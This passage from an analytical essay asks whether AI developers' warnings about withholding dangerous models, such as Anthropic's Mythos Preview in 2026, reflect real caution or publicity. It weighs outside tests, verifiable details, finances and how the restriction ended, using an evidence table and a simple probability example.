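Researchers can describe this gap with surveys more easily than they can explain it. Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users can't measure it well because it left out the lightest users. If a survey of the whole public found that heavy users thought AI more capable, using a strong model may have impressed them, or people who were already impressed may have used it more. A developer could test this better by giving a random sample of free users the strongest public model for a month, with some suggested tasks, and asking them before and after what they think AI can do. This would be cheap to run and would also show how much of the gap remains once people have access to the model.

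### Caution or publicity?

The same gap makes warnings about unreleased models hard to believe. Someone whose chatbot gets a football score wrong may suspect advertising when its maker says it has built a model too dangerous to release. Critics called such warnings advertising when OpenAI made them about GPT-2 in 2019 and when Anthropic made them about Mythos Preview in 2026.

The charge that a company is holding back a model for publicity combines a claim about the model's danger with a claim about the company's motive. The two are separate, since a company can be sincerely mistaken about a danger or describe a real one accurately because it makes good publicity. Only the danger matters to someone deciding whether to patch their software. The motive helps predict what the company will do next time, when holding back a model may be less flattering or more expensive.

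An alarming announcement reveals almost nothing about whether the warning is accurate, because a frightened company and one that wants attention are about equally likely to make it. Outside tests are more useful because their results depend more on whether the warning is accurate. Suppose independent testers would confirm a jump in ability 80% of the time if the warning were accurate and 20% of the time if it were exaggerated. Someone who initially considered both equally likely should put the chance that the warning was accurate at 80% after a confirmation.

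| Evidence | Would suggest caution | Would suggest marketing | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | They confirm the dangerous ability | Older models do as well | A large gain in exploiting flaws; an uncertain one in finding them |
| Details others can check | The company commits to them early | It offers only anecdotes | Counts of confirmed and patched flaws, and hashes of descriptions still secret |
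| Money | The company turns away willing buyers | It sells exclusivity at a premium | No public sales for two months; up to $100 million in credits for partners, then a high price |
| Ending the restriction | It sets a condition and keeps to it | It lifts the restriction when convenient | It named better safeguards as the condition in April and released Fable 5 in June |

The warning about Mythos Preview's abilities holds up fairly well, because outsiders with no product to sell confirmed part of it. Anthropic's publicity exceeded the evidence most in its claim about finding flaws.

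The financial evidence about Anthropic's motives is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave up sales, but credits cost an AI developer less than their face value to provide, and offering them introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers. A shortage of computers could also have made a small launch attractive, but Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid for their usage, which is evidence that it was acting out of caution.

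The end of the restriction is the weakest part of Anthropic's case. The company said that, as far as it knew, nobody had good enough safeguards, and a week later it announced that its own were good enough. Work on the new classifiers must have been well advanced by the first statement, so skeptics could fairly ask what changed in that week. Its later pricing is more reassuring, since approved users of Mythos pay no more than the public price of Fable.

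Exaggerating a danger also carries a risk that advertising usually doesn't, because the government may believe the claim. Anthropic's warnings supplied much of the argument for the federal directive that took Fable 5 offline in June. The company probably didn't foresee the directive, so it reveals little about what Anthropic intended in April. But the next developer now has to consider that calling a model dangerous can lead the government to stop its sale.

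Some of the best evidence will come when Anthropic publishes the descriptions behind its hashes. Security researchers can then check whether the flaws were as serious as Anthropic claimed and whether older models could have found them. If Anthropic still has not published the descriptions long after the patches are out, the sceptics will have a stronger argument than they had in April.
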